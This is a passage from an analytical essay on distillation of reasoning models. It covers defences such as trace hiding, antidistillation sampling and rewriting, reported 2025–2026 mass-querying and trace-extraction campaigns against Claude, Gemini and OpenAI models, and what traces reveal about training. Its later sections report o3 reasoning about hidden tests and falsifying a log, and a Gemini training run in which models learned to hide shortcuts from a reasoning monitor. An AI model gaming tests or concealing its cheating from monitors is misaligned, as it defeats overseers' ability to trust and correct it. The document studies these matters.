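OpenAI came to a different conclusion in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026. The teacher, a model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, worked on programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI trained one copy of a student on the reasoning summaries that users can see and another on the exact traces, then gave both a small amount of reinforcement learning. The scores below are from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news article. ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browsers, and SEC-bench Pro also tests security skills.

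| Student's training | ExploitBench | SEC-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 13.9% | 1.5% |
| Exact traces | 20.3% | 13.3% |
| Summaries, then reinforcement learning | 26.2% | 30.6% |
| Exact traces, then reinforcement learning | 36.0% | 38.4% |

After reinforcement learning, the gap narrowed from 11.8 points to 7.8 on one test and widened from 6.4 to 9.8 on the other. OpenAI concluded that large numbers of exact traces can teach skills that carry over to other tasks, even when the traces come from permitted work, and that protecting the traces limits this transfer.

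This result conflicts less than it seems to with the Oxford-led work of Javaheri and colleagues. OpenAI trained its student on unexpanded summaries, which Javaheri's group also found to be a poor substitute for full traces. A competitor would first expand the summaries into full reasoning. OpenAI's result therefore shows that exact traces are better than summaries, but not how much protection remains once someone has rebuilt the reasoning.

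Rebuilding would probably recover less on OpenAI's tasks than it did on mathematics. Half of Claude's traces in Javaheri's experiment were no longer than 175 tokens, so a summary could keep nearly everything in them. OpenAI's students could use about 520,000 tokens on a test problem. If the teacher's work was of similar length, its summaries must have left out most of the failed attempts and the reasons for abandoning them. A maths answer also often includes its derivation, whereas a corrected line of code doesn't show how anyone found the mistake. Zhang's method of rebuilding traces improved performance in mathematics but not in programming.

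The student's token limit also matters. When OpenAI's students could use only about 16,000 tokens, the order on ExploitBench reversed, with the student trained on summaries ahead 18.0% to 13.6%, according to 日本時事新聞. Perhaps the other student had learned to reason at length and ran out of tokens. Javaheri's students had a limit of 2,048 tokens, which would hide any advantage that appears only in long reasoning.

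Size and further training could also contribute, but it is harder to say in which direction. OpenAI's student was almost certainly much larger than 3 billion parameters, since it could exploit flaws in real software, and a larger student can learn more from the details of a trace. It also had only light reinforcement learning, and a longer run might have removed the gap, although more training produced one in Javaheri's second round. Comparing rebuilt traces with exact ones, using a large student on long programming tasks, would settle the matter, but nobody has done this yet. OpenAI has said that it is continuing with other students and training procedures.

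For now, hiding the trace looks like a weak defence against copying for short problems whose answers include the working, and a stronger one for long tasks that a summary can only outline. Long tasks are more commercially valuable, so OpenAI's policy makes sense as protection even if a competitor could still distil its models' skill at school mathematics. However, OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion, and the evidence comes from a single student model.

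### Altering the traces

A developer can also let people read the reasoning but change it so that it teaches a student badly. In the method described in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), the teacher's choice of each token depends partly on how much harm the token would do to a student. The developer uses a small model of its own to estimate that harm, meaning how far training on the token would raise a student's loss on some chosen task. The teacher then picks each token with a probability proportional to

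p(token) × e^(λ × harm)

where p is the teacher's ordinary probability and λ sets the strength of the defence. At λ = 0 the teacher writes normally.

The formula makes the teacher less accurate for honest users. Suppose that at the end of the divisor question the teacher gives the correct "21" a probability of 0.9 and the wrong "7" a probability of 0.06. If λ × harm is 2 for "7" and 0 for "21", the weight on "7" rises to 0.44. Counting only those two tokens, the teacher now picks the right one 67% of the time instead of 94%. At high strengths the text becomes incoherent. Javaheri and colleagues print a trace for a problem about the prices of burgers and sodas. In it, the teacher assumes both prices at the start, prices a soda at 45 cents when the answer is 90, and then produces unrelated instructions for a maths teacher.

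They tested the defence at strengths that cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its normal level. Even at the mildest setting, a model that normally answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly would answer only 72, a loss few companies would accept. After distillation, the student, Qwen2.5-0.5B, had an average score of 38.0% with normal traces, and 34.9%, 30.7% and 13.1% as the defence grew stronger. After reinforcement learning, it scored about 41% with normal traces and with the two weaker settings, but only 34.3% with the strongest.

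Javaheri and colleagues take this as a sign that reinforcement learning can break the defence. But the same student reached 40.3% with reinforcement learning alone, so normal traces had given it almost no lasting benefit for the defence to remove. The Llama student is more informative because distillation did help it, and the defence still worked. After reinforcement learning, it averaged 27.9% with normal traces, 22.3% with the mildest setting and 21.4% with the next, both below the 24.3% it reached without distillation. The group suggests that the student may simply have had a worse teacher. This is plausible, since settings too weak to hurt the teacher noticeably didn't hurt the student either. The main objection to the defence is therefore the harm to users, which is more serious than the objection about reinforcement learning.

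Trace rewriting avoids this drawback because it does not change the answer. The teacher solves the problem as usual, and a language model then rewrites the reasoning before anyone outside sees it. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, found that simple rewriting instructions made the traces much less useful to a student, while the teacher stayed as accurate as before or improved. However, users no longer see the reasoning that led to the answer. If a programmer is trying to find the step where a model misread a prompt, the rewritten trace may no longer contain it.

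Javaheri and colleagues didn't test rewriting with reinforcement learning, but they doubt that any such defence would last. If a rewritten trace still explains the solution to a person, another model can probably restate it to suit a student model. Removing the explanation would prevent this, but it would harm a mathematician who wants a proof as much as a competitor who wants training data. Zhang and colleagues point out that it's easier to ignore the altered trace and rebuild one from the answer.

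Rewriting could still help a developer find out who has copied its model. Ma and colleagues also used it to plant a watermark, a hidden pattern in the text that a student model picks up in training. The developer can later detect that pattern in the student with almost no false alarms. It is an open question whether the pattern would survive if the copier rebuilt the reasoning before training on it.

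## Mass querying of Claude, Gemini and GPT in 2025 and 2026

Most of the public evidence about companies that distil models without permission comes from the developers of those models. The companies have no reason to disclose what they did, whereas researchers who distil a model for an experiment usually publish their work. On 23 February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had held over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a prompt and a response, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google described a smaller campaign against Gemini the same month, and OpenAI described one against its own models in September.

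None of the three developers published the logs, but their descriptions of the prompts are still useful, because a company that sends millions of prompts to a rival's model is presumably asking for what it most wants and can't easily produce on its own.

### What the three companies asked Claude for

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming by agents; using and coordinating software tools |
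| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents; programming and data analysis; agents that operate a computer; computer vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning on many kinds of task; grading against rubrics; harmless substitutes for politically sensitive questions |

MiniMax accounts for nearly 80% of the exchanges and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for less than 1%, so most of the traffic was about agents. Competition mathematics, the subject of most distillation experiments, isn't on the list.

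Agents are an attractive target partly because much of their work is visible. When Claude fixes a bug for a customer, it writes a command, the customer's software runs it, and the result goes back to Claude. Anthropic can hide the reasoning between commands, which may protect long tasks better than it protects school mathematics, but it can't hide the commands themselves. The customer therefore has a record of which files Claude opened, which tests it ran and what it tried after a test failed, and a student model can learn from that record through ordinary fine-tuning.

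MiniMax also seems to have cared which Claude model it used. When Anthropic released a new one during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The older model would have been enough if MiniMax had only wanted a large supply of competent code.

DeepSeek and Moonshot also wanted Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek's prompts gave Claude a finished response and asked it to imagine and write out, step by step, the reasoning behind it. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model to do this. Like the traces their model rebuilt, the reasoning Claude wrote may not resemble the hidden trace. Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's traces in a later phase of its campaign.

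Some prompts asked for problems instead of solutions. Anthropic says the companies wanted either good responses to train on or tens of thousands of new tasks for reinforcement learning. A laboratory that can write a good grader may still run short of tasks hard enough to teach its model anything.

Anthropic identified the companies partly from data attached to the requests. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. This is better evidence of who sent the prompts than of why. Toner (2026) pointed out in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee that the 16 million exchanges are those Anthropic *judged* to be attempts at distillation. An engineer at MiniMax who used Claude to write ordinary code would also generate a lot of "agentic coding". Anthropic says that the volume, structure and focus of the prompts differed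 from normal use, and gives the example of a request for expert data analysis that arrived in tens of thousands of variations. It doesn't say how many exchanges it might have misclassified.

### Claude as a grader

DeepSeek's use of Claude for grading differs from ordinary distillation. Suppose DeepSeek wants its model to get better at explaining Euclid's algorithm to a ten-year-old. No program can grade such an explanation, so DeepSeek writes a rubric that assigns points for criteria such as accuracy, simple wording and a good example. DeepSeek's model writes four explanations, and Claude scores them 7, 5, 5 and 3 out of 10.

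DeepSeek's reinforcement learning algorithm can use these numbers directly. It subtracts the average, 5, from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, 1.41, so the best explanation gets +1.41, the worst gets −1.41 and the other two get zero. The model learns only from text it wrote itself, and Claude supplies just the four scores, with no answer or trace to imitate.

A rival model's judgments are most useful where checking is hard. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives the example of converting a large program into another programming language without breaking any of its features. Only a very capable model can judge whether the conversion succeeded. The report also describes companies using a rival's model to clean data by picking out duplicates, errors and poor examples. In that case too,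 the useful output may be as short as "keep" or "discard".

Hiding the reasoning does not stop either practice, because the score is in the answer, which the user still sees. The developer can try to detect such requests or forbid them. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's revised usage policies, in force since 20 November 2026, forbid anyone building a substitute for its models from using them for grading, ranking, selecting data or writing training tasks. The ban also covers people who do this on someone else's behalf.

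A model that DeepSeek trained against Claude's scores could learn to exploit Claude's flaws as a grader, as R1 did with DeepSeek's own preference grader. The scores also reveal little about how Anthropic trained Claude. They reflect Claude's judgement, which came from that training, but DeepSeek wrote the rubrics and supplied the attempts, and Anthropic's own tasks and graders stayed private.

### Gemini's reasoning in other languages

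According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), someone sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts meant to make it output its full reasoning trace instead of a summary. One instruction required the "thinking content" to be in the main language of the user's input. Google concluded from the breadth of the questions that the senders wanted to copy Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English.

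An ordinary user might well give the same instruction, since someone who asks a question in Korean would rather read the reasoning in Korean. But it would also be useful to a company preparing training data, because traces in a single language would not have the language mixing that DeepSeek had to train out of R1.

Google said it recognised the attack in real time and "lowered the risk", protecting the internal traces. It didn't say how many traces, if any, got out, or who sent the queries. It attributed such attacks in general to researchers and private companies around the world, so its account of this campaign isn't evidence against any particular Chinese company.

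Google says these attacks aim to clone "proprietary logic", and it lists specialised training data among the things it protects. Its case study describes only an attempt to copy reasoning ability, and gives no indication that the senders asked for or obtained Gemini's training data.

### The July 2026 campaign against OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a campaign by people who wanted its models' exact reasoning traces. They got the models to reproduce, in readable form, reasoning that OpenAI had withheld from the answers.

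*OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the activity began at a low level on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI saw 16,000 matching requests from about 4,000 users. By 28 July, when OpenAI said it had fully disrupted the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of this activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot. It wasn't sure the rest was related, so the 15,000 users can't all be counted as Moonshot's. Johnson notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for the attribution. The company told CyberScoop, the news site that ran the article, that it was withholding further information for security reasons. Anthropic, by contrast, had described how it linked accounts to Moonshot's staff.

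OpenAI hasn't said how many of the 16,000 requests succeeded. If all of them did, the operators got nearly as many traces as the 17,000 that more than tripled a student model's AIME score in Li and colleagues' experiment. Moonshot's models were far stronger than that student and would probably gain less from the same number. Still, 16,000 exact traces could be more useful than a much larger number of ordinary answers.

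OpenAI later tested how well its newer models resist this kind of extraction. Six AI models acted as attackers and could change their approach based on what they saw, but they had only the information available to an outside user. The table gives their average success rate, which OpenAI published in November.

| Target of the attack | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
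|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning about the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

Suppose an operator wants 1,000 traces, the number in the s1 experiment, and every attack has the same chance of success. Against the original safeguards, about 1,850 attacks targeting reasoning about earlier requests would be enough. Against the updated safeguards, the operator would need 500,000, or about 111,000 if the attacks targeted reasoning about the current request. A determined company could send that many, but OpenAI would have far more chances to notice. webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) reports that OpenAI was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

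These figures may make the new safeguards look stronger than they are. The method used in July was new to OpenAI, and a test with automated attackers may miss the next new method. The two columns differ in model as well as safeguards, so the improvement can't be credited to the safeguards alone. OpenAI didn't publish how often it blocks legitimate requests. Anthropic did when it announced similar protections in October, according to 日本時事新聞. It put wrongly blocked requests at under 0.1% and said that reasoning extracted through its own platform had fallen to a tenth in some cases and to less than a hundredth in others.

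The tests cover only reasoning traces. A model whose reasoning is hidden can still write code, create tasks and grade other models' work, which is much of what the three companies wanted from Claude.

### What 150,000 and 13 million exchanges could supply

Nathan Lambert of the non-profit Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges with Claude contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is an average of roughly 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. If the average was the same for all three companies, they collected the following amounts.

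| Company | At 10,000 tokens per exchange | At 25,000 tokens per exchange |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1.5 billion | 3.75 billion |
| Moonshot | 34 billion | 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 130 billion | 325 billion |

CNAS quotes Lambert's estimate and says that even divided among three companies, the total exceeds R1's fine-tuning set "by orders of magnitude". It uses the research organisation Epoch AI's estimate of 6.4 billion tokens for that set, while DeepSeek's own figures imply about 4.3 billion. At 6.4 billion, an equal share would be 8 to 21 times the size of the set, or about one order of magnitude. But the shares were unequal, and MiniMax's would be 20 to 50 times the size of the set, while DeepSeek's would be smaller than it.

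Both ends of Lambert's range could also overstate the amount of useful text. In agentic work, the customer's software usually resends the whole conversation with each new request, so a count of all tokens would include the same text many times, and much of that text would be the customer's own files. If Claude wrote only 500 new tokens per exchange, DeepSeek would have 75 million tokens of Claude's writing and MiniMax would have 6.5 billion, which is still more than R1's entire fine-tuning set.

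If an agent needs 50 exchanges to finish a programming task, 13 million exchanges would cover 260,000 tasks. That would be a very large collection of complete examples, each recording how a leading model approached a task. It would be a minor source of text for initial training, since even 325 billion tokens is about 2% of what DeepSeek used for V3-Base.

The value of 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek depends on how it divided them. If each exchange produced a written-out line of reasoning, DeepSeek would have more examples than the 100,000 that greatly improved a small model in Guha and colleagues' experiments. If each produced a grade, Claude could have judged the 66,000 preference pairs in R1's training twice. The grades would have covered only 293 of R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps if used directly in reinforcement learning, at 512 attempts per step. DeepSeek split the exchanges among several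 purposes, so each purpose probably got fewer than these figures assume.

All three collections would be cheap. At $10 per million tokens, DeepSeek's would cost at most $37,500 and MiniMax's between $1.3 million and $3.25 million.

### How much distillation contributed

Anthropic says that the rapid advances of these Chinese laboratories depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. It gives volumes and targets but no measurement of how much any model improved.

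CNAS makes the fullest case that the contribution is large. It argues that well-run companies in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't go to this much trouble if it didn't help them. It cites Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who said that Chinese AI companies must stop relying on shortcuts, and a former ByteDance engineer who appeared to confirm that the practice is widespread. It also points out that China has fewer firms that sell expert-written data and practice environments for reinforcement learning, so its laboratories may have to get this material from American models.

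The low price of the outputs weakens the argument from effort. A company can sensibly spend $3 million on data that improves its model a little, so the spending shows only that MiniMax expected some benefit. The shortage of data suppliers is a better argument, especially for agentic work, because the public web has few complete records of someone doing the task. But Interconnected's blog post *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that Chinese firms will supply such data once there is enough demand, since the business is easy to enter. It predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback, worst for independent laboratories, since large technology companies have data of their own, such as ByteDance's video.

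*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that text from leading models is an efficient way to get a new model started on reasoning, but calls distillation "far from being the primary driver" of Chinese progress. On this view, cutting off access wouldn't slow Chinese laboratories much. The experiments with small student models are compatible with this, since a thousand traces seemed mostly to bring out abilities that a strong student already had.

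Chinese laboratories could also train on the outputs of other models. Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are now good enough to teach others, so a laboratory need not use Claude or GPT. That weakens the claim that it *must* have done so, but doesn't settle where the ability first came from. If MiniMax learned from Claude and another company then learned from MiniMax's open model, the second company would have benefited from Claude without sending Anthropic any prompts, a possibility that worries CNAS.

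Laboratories can also catch up without using a rival's outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* examines how those with less computing power keep pace. It suggests that they probably don't make more breakthroughs than their richer rivals, but may replicate other laboratories' innovations. OpenAI helped rivals do this by announcing that reinforcement learning had worked for o1.

A direct test would be to train the same model with and without the distilled data and compare the results. CNAS concedes that outsiders have neither the base models nor the data, and that the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models is inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming tests than on abstract puzzles, which could result from distillation, if programming is easier to copy, or from Chinese companies putting more of their limited resources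 into programming.

On the published evidence, distillation probably improved MiniMax's programming agents noticeably, because the collection was large under any reasonable assumption and targeted that skill. The case is weaker for Moonshot because less is known about how it used the data. For DeepSeek, 150,000 exchanges could have improved particular skills or a grader, but they are too few to explain the general strength of its models. All these numbers are minimums, since Anthropic could count only what it detected. The American agencies' advisory alleges much wider collection by DeepSeek but doesn't give the figures needed for a similar estimate.

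### Interests and replies

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse of copying their models. Johnson notes that Moonshot's Kimi is one of several Chinese models that offer good-enough performance free or at low cost. The American companies benefit if customers and officials see these models as copies. Anthropic uses its account of the querying to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which would hold back the same competitors. OpenAI also supports tighter controls, as well as sanctions on foreign groups that extract capabilities.

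That interest gives more reason to doubt the accusers' conclusions than their counts. A developer can measure its own traffic, and inventing 13 million exchanges would be risky because cloud providers and other companies hold some of the same records. But none of the accusers can see a competitor's training run, so the claim that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on distillation is an inference, and it suits Anthropic's policy goals.

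The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* treats the two companies' complaints of data theft as ironic. The irony may affect how much sympathy they deserve, but it isn't evidence of whether someone sent Gemini 100,000 prompts.

The accused companies have said little. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but the article included no reply. The Chinese government rejected the American agencies' allegations in September but did not address whether MiniMax sent the 13 million prompts or what it did with the responses.

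## What a reasoning trace shows about how its model was trained

Someone who obtains a model's full reasoning traces can use them to train a student model, and may also find clues to how the developer trained the original model, such as a quoted rule or a remark about a hidden test. From the traces alone, a reader can make good guesses about what the training rewarded and about a few of the texts it included. But most of the training process leaves no recognisable signs in the traces, and different processes can leave the same signs.

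In a few cases the developer has also published its training method, so outsiders can check guesses based on the traces against it.

### Rules quoted from a policy

Some models cite their developer's rules as they reason. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) includes an o1 trace for a request in a simple letter-substitution code. The user asked for an untraceable way to take payments for a pornographic website and told o1 not to print the decoded message. In its trace, o1 decodes the message, writes "Let's check the policy", decides that the user wants help evading the police, and refuses.

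A reader of o1's traces would correctly guess that OpenAI had taught it the text of its safety rules. OpenAI first trained a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then placed the relevant rules before each safety prompt, collected the model's traces and answers, and deleted the rules from these examples. Fine-tuning on the examples taught the model to recall the rules without having them in the prompt. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning with a grader that could read the rules.

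The trace doesn't reveal these stages. The model that wrote OpenAI's training examples had the rules in its prompt, and the finished model learned to write the same way without them. A reader who sees o1 cite a policy therefore can't tell whether o1 learned the policy in training or was given it in a hidden prompt. The trace shows no sign of the grader either. Other groups have used different material to teach models to reason about safety. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes SafeChain and STAR-1, two collections of detailed reasoning about harmful requests, and Context Reasoner, whose makers built their examples from regulations.

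The rules in a trace may also be false. In the case of the Chinese university, o1 made up a rule against writing a study plan, so anyone reconstructing OpenAI's policy from traces would include rules that OpenAI never wrote. A rule that appears in the same words across hundreds of traces is more likely to be real.

### Remarks about graders and hidden tests

Models trained by reinforcement learning sometimes write about how their work will be scored. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published raw excerpts of this kind from o3 in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026). The excerpts come from a version of o3 that OpenAI had trained for capability but not yet for safety.

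In one test, o3 faced an impossible programming task. It considered a workaround and whether "hidden tests" would detect it. In another test, which gave o3 an incentive to falsify a log, it speculated that the scoring might use a language model to judge whether its response was believable, or might classify the text or look for certain keywords.

The first excerpt suggests that OpenAI trained o3 on programming tasks with hidden tests. That is plausible but unsurprising, since grading code with tests is standard practice. The second excerpt shows that a trace can mislead readers about training. OpenAI had not trained this version of o3 on scenarios like the log test, so o3 could not have learned how anyone graded them, and it made three different guesses. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that a model can correctly recognize that it is being tested and still be wrong about which behaviour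 scores well.

They had versions of o3 from different points in its training, so they could say more about where such remarks come from. Over one stretch of reinforcement learning, the share of safety tests in which o3 wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. It also wrote more about reward and more often searched its surroundings for a grader. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the change, because in the log test the remarks increased while the traces stayed about the same length. Someone who finds many such remarks in a new model's traces can therefore be fairly confident that its developer used a lot of reinforcement learning, as OpenAI had already announced it did for o3.

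A lack of such remarks is weaker evidence of how a model was trained. After the rest of o3's training, the share of samples with remarks about scoring or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% in the log test, but only from 62.1% to 58.3% in the impossible programming task. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't yet know whether o3 stopped considering these things in the log test or only stopped writing about them.

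The o3 excerpts also contain odd vocabulary and clipped grammar, as in "Myself want to pass". This fits OpenAI's statement that it doesn't train its models' reasoning to please readers, but the words are easy to misread. "Watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare early in training and later came to mean whoever or whatever was checking the model's work. The researchers needed extensive manual review to notice this. Across five tests, o3 mentioned "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", using the name loosely for things related to deception, testing or alignment. A reader who didn't know this might conclude that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had helped to train o3.

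Remarks like these are also rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed them in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. OpenAI counted 16,000 requests at the peak of the July campaign, and at a rate of 0.03%, that many traces would contain about five such remarks. An outsider could find more by writing prompts like Apollo's.

Traces recorded during training would be much more useful to a rival. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that a model in training had discovered two ways to cheat that affected nearly all its training environments, the simulated settings in which it practised. A monitor that read the model's reasoning was very good at flagging attempts to get round the tests. A competitor who read the same traces could learn about specific weaknesses in OpenAI's graders, but normally only the developer has training traces.

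### Language and length

R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, mixed Chinese and English in its traces. A reader could infer that its grader didn't score the language it reasoned in, and DeepSeek's published account confirms this. A trace in a single language is harder to interpret. *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*, a newsletter article, attributes the improvement in R1 to DeepSeek's use of a small number of long examples, but DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, and either method could produce a trace in one language.

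Most reasoning models write longer traces for harder problems. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 90 problems from AIME and the programming site Codeforces. The group obtained hidden traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through a flaw in the companies' interfaces, which the companies addressed after the group reported it. The problems that drew long traces from Opus also tended to draw long ones from Moonshot's Kimi-K3, with a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 means an identical order. Since different companies trained these models, trace length seems to depend heavily on the problem, so a reader can't infer much about training from the fact that it varies.

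The typical length differs more between models. The median trace was 1,100 tokens for Opus and 1,700 for Sol, but between 5,700 and 25,400 for six open models. Short traces might come from a length penalty, which Moonshot used in training an earlier model, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi k1.5, China's next o1 competitor*. They might also come from fine-tuning on short examples, or from a stronger model that needs fewer attempts. Long traces aren't proof of reinforcement learning either, since Li and colleagues' student learned to write them through fine-tuning alone.

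### A remembered answer

A trace can also show that a model has seen a particular problem before. One problem in Panfilov and colleagues' collection gives the distances between six points on a line and asks for the area of a triangle. Opus begins its trace by calling it "a known AIME problem" and gives the correct answer, 468, before working through it. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a lucky guess is unlikely, and the problem was probably in Opus's training data.

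This is better evidence than a remark about a grader because a reader can check the answer. It still doesn't show how Anthropic used the problem, which could have been on a web page in the initial training data or among the tasks used for reinforcement learning. An outsider who tested thousands of problems this way could list many that Opus has memorized, but wouldn't learn what share of the training data they made up.

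### Google's accidental penalty

Some outsiders have used traces to infer what a developer didn't do in training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* praises OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping training pressure off its models' reasoning. Its main evidence is that OpenAI's models, including o3, often say openly in their traces that they intend to misbehave. If OpenAI had penalised such statements, the models would presumably have stopped making them. Redwood had also heard that people at OpenAI were working hard to prevent such training.

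Google has since published a case that tests this reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts, or ways to score well without doing the task properly, to a model's reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and didn't produce any model Google released.

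During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's traces, but features of its solutions that suggested shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

The 61% is a fall in wording, and the number of shortcuts the model discussed openly must have fallen much less. If the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and 26% more, or 1,260, at the end, it would have openly discussed 888 at the start and 801 at the end, a drop of only 10%. The model probably used fewer words about each shortcut and also left more of them out.

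An outsider with traces from the end of the run would have had trouble working out the cause. They would have had to identify shortcuts from the solutions, since the traces didn't mention many of them. They would then have found that the model had openly discussed 63.6% of its shortcuts. By Redwood's reasoning, this would wrongly suggest that Google had not penalised the traces. Open discussion of shortcuts is better evidence against a strong, lasting penalty than against a weak or brief one.

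The outsider who also had traces from the start would see the model becoming less open, but this could have other causes. Google might have fine-tuned the model on traces with the admissions removed, or the model might have become so used to a shortcut that it no longer needed to work it out in writing. Google could rule out such explanations because mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a similar run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning. Without that comparison, even someone with every trace from the affected run could only guess at the cause.

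A developer can miss the problem too. The Redwood post says that a technical error exposed about 8% of reasoning traces to the reward during Claude Mythos's training, and had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic had the traces and the training records, but the error went unnoticed for a long time. Perhaps nobody was looking for it, or it barely changed how the traces read.

OpenAI had seen a similar effect in its own experiments, where models under enough pressure learned to hide their intentions in their reasoning, as Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. So a reader who finds no mention of cheating can't tell whether the model has learned not to cheat or to hide its cheating.

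### Claude's traces compared with those of Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.2

Traces may also help show whether a company trained its model on another company's reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues looked for signs of this in several open models, including Moonshot's Kimi-K3 and Z.AI's GLM-5.2. A month later the American agencies accused Moonshot and Z.AI of distillation.

The group placed the first four words of an Opus trace at the start of each open model's reasoning and let the model continue. If the model had learned from Claude's reasoning, those words might bring out a similar style. For comparison, they also let the model start on its own, or gave it four words from one of its own earlier traces or from a trace by Kimi-K2.5, an older Moonshot model.

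They then trained a simple classifier to distinguish each set of traces from Opus's by the frequency of short strings of characters. The classifier's score, the AUC, is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen Opus trace as more Opus-like than a randomly chosen trace from the other model. A score of 1 means it always ranks the Opus trace higher, and 0.5 is no better than chance. They also listed the 40 most distinctive words and phrases in each set of traces and counted how many appeared on both lists.

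| Model | AUC, without and with Opus's words | Distinctive phrases shared with Opus | Median trace length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 0.99, then 0.97 | None, then 12 of 68 | 5,700, then 2,500 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.99, then 0.94 | None, then 15 of 65 | 17,600, then 7,800 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.98 or higher in both | At most 5% | Little change |
| Inkling, from Thinking Machines | 0.98 or higher in both | At most 5% | Little change |

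The shared phrases were mannerisms such as "hmm let me reconsider". Kimi-K3 also shared 12 of 68 phrases, mostly hedges such as "perhaps" and "likely", with GPT-5.6 Sol before receiving any of Sol's words.

The visible answers changed too. On 30 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the group gave the models the first 1% of Opus's trace, often only five or six tokens. Kimi-K3's answers resembled Opus's more closely on 29 of the 30. On science and mathematics questions, the overlap in wording between Kimi-K3's answers and Opus's rose from 0.160 to 0.305, while Inkling's overlap with Opus rose only from 0.205 to 0.217. When Kimi-K3 and Inkling received each other's words instead, neither changed significantly.

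For example, on a question about the mathematician Louis Bachelier, Kimi-K3 normally began its reasoning with "We need answer. Need parse historical claim." When its reasoning instead started with the words "Louis Bachelier was", taken from Opus's trace, it continued in complete sentences, as Opus had. But those words would lead almost any model to write a complete sentence. The comparison with Inkling weakens this objection, though a model that normally writes in fragments has more room to change.

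The group also checked whether the open models had memorised Opus's reasoning, and found no practical sign of it. Given only the question, Kimi-K3 would need about 10 billion attempts to reproduce a 16-token stretch of one of Opus's traces. It was much more likely to reproduce Opus's visible answers when given the full trace, and would need about 100,000 attempts to match 16 tokens. On the same test, GLM-5.2 would need about 10 million attempts, and Inkling and DeepSeek-V4-Flash would need more than 100 trillion.

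Panfilov and colleagues say their analysis "cannot causally establish distillation". They had few problems to work with, their copies of the hidden traces may contain errors, and they ran the open models through outside services whose settings they couldn't control.

Some of the change in Kimi-K3's traces must be a general reaction to an unfamiliar opening rather than a response specific to Claude. Four words from Kimi-K2.5 lowered its AUC against Opus to 0.96, slightly further than Opus's own words did, and shortened its median trace to 3,500 tokens. The evidence for GLM-5.2 is somewhat stronger, but the classifier could still distinguish its traces from Opus's 94% of the time.

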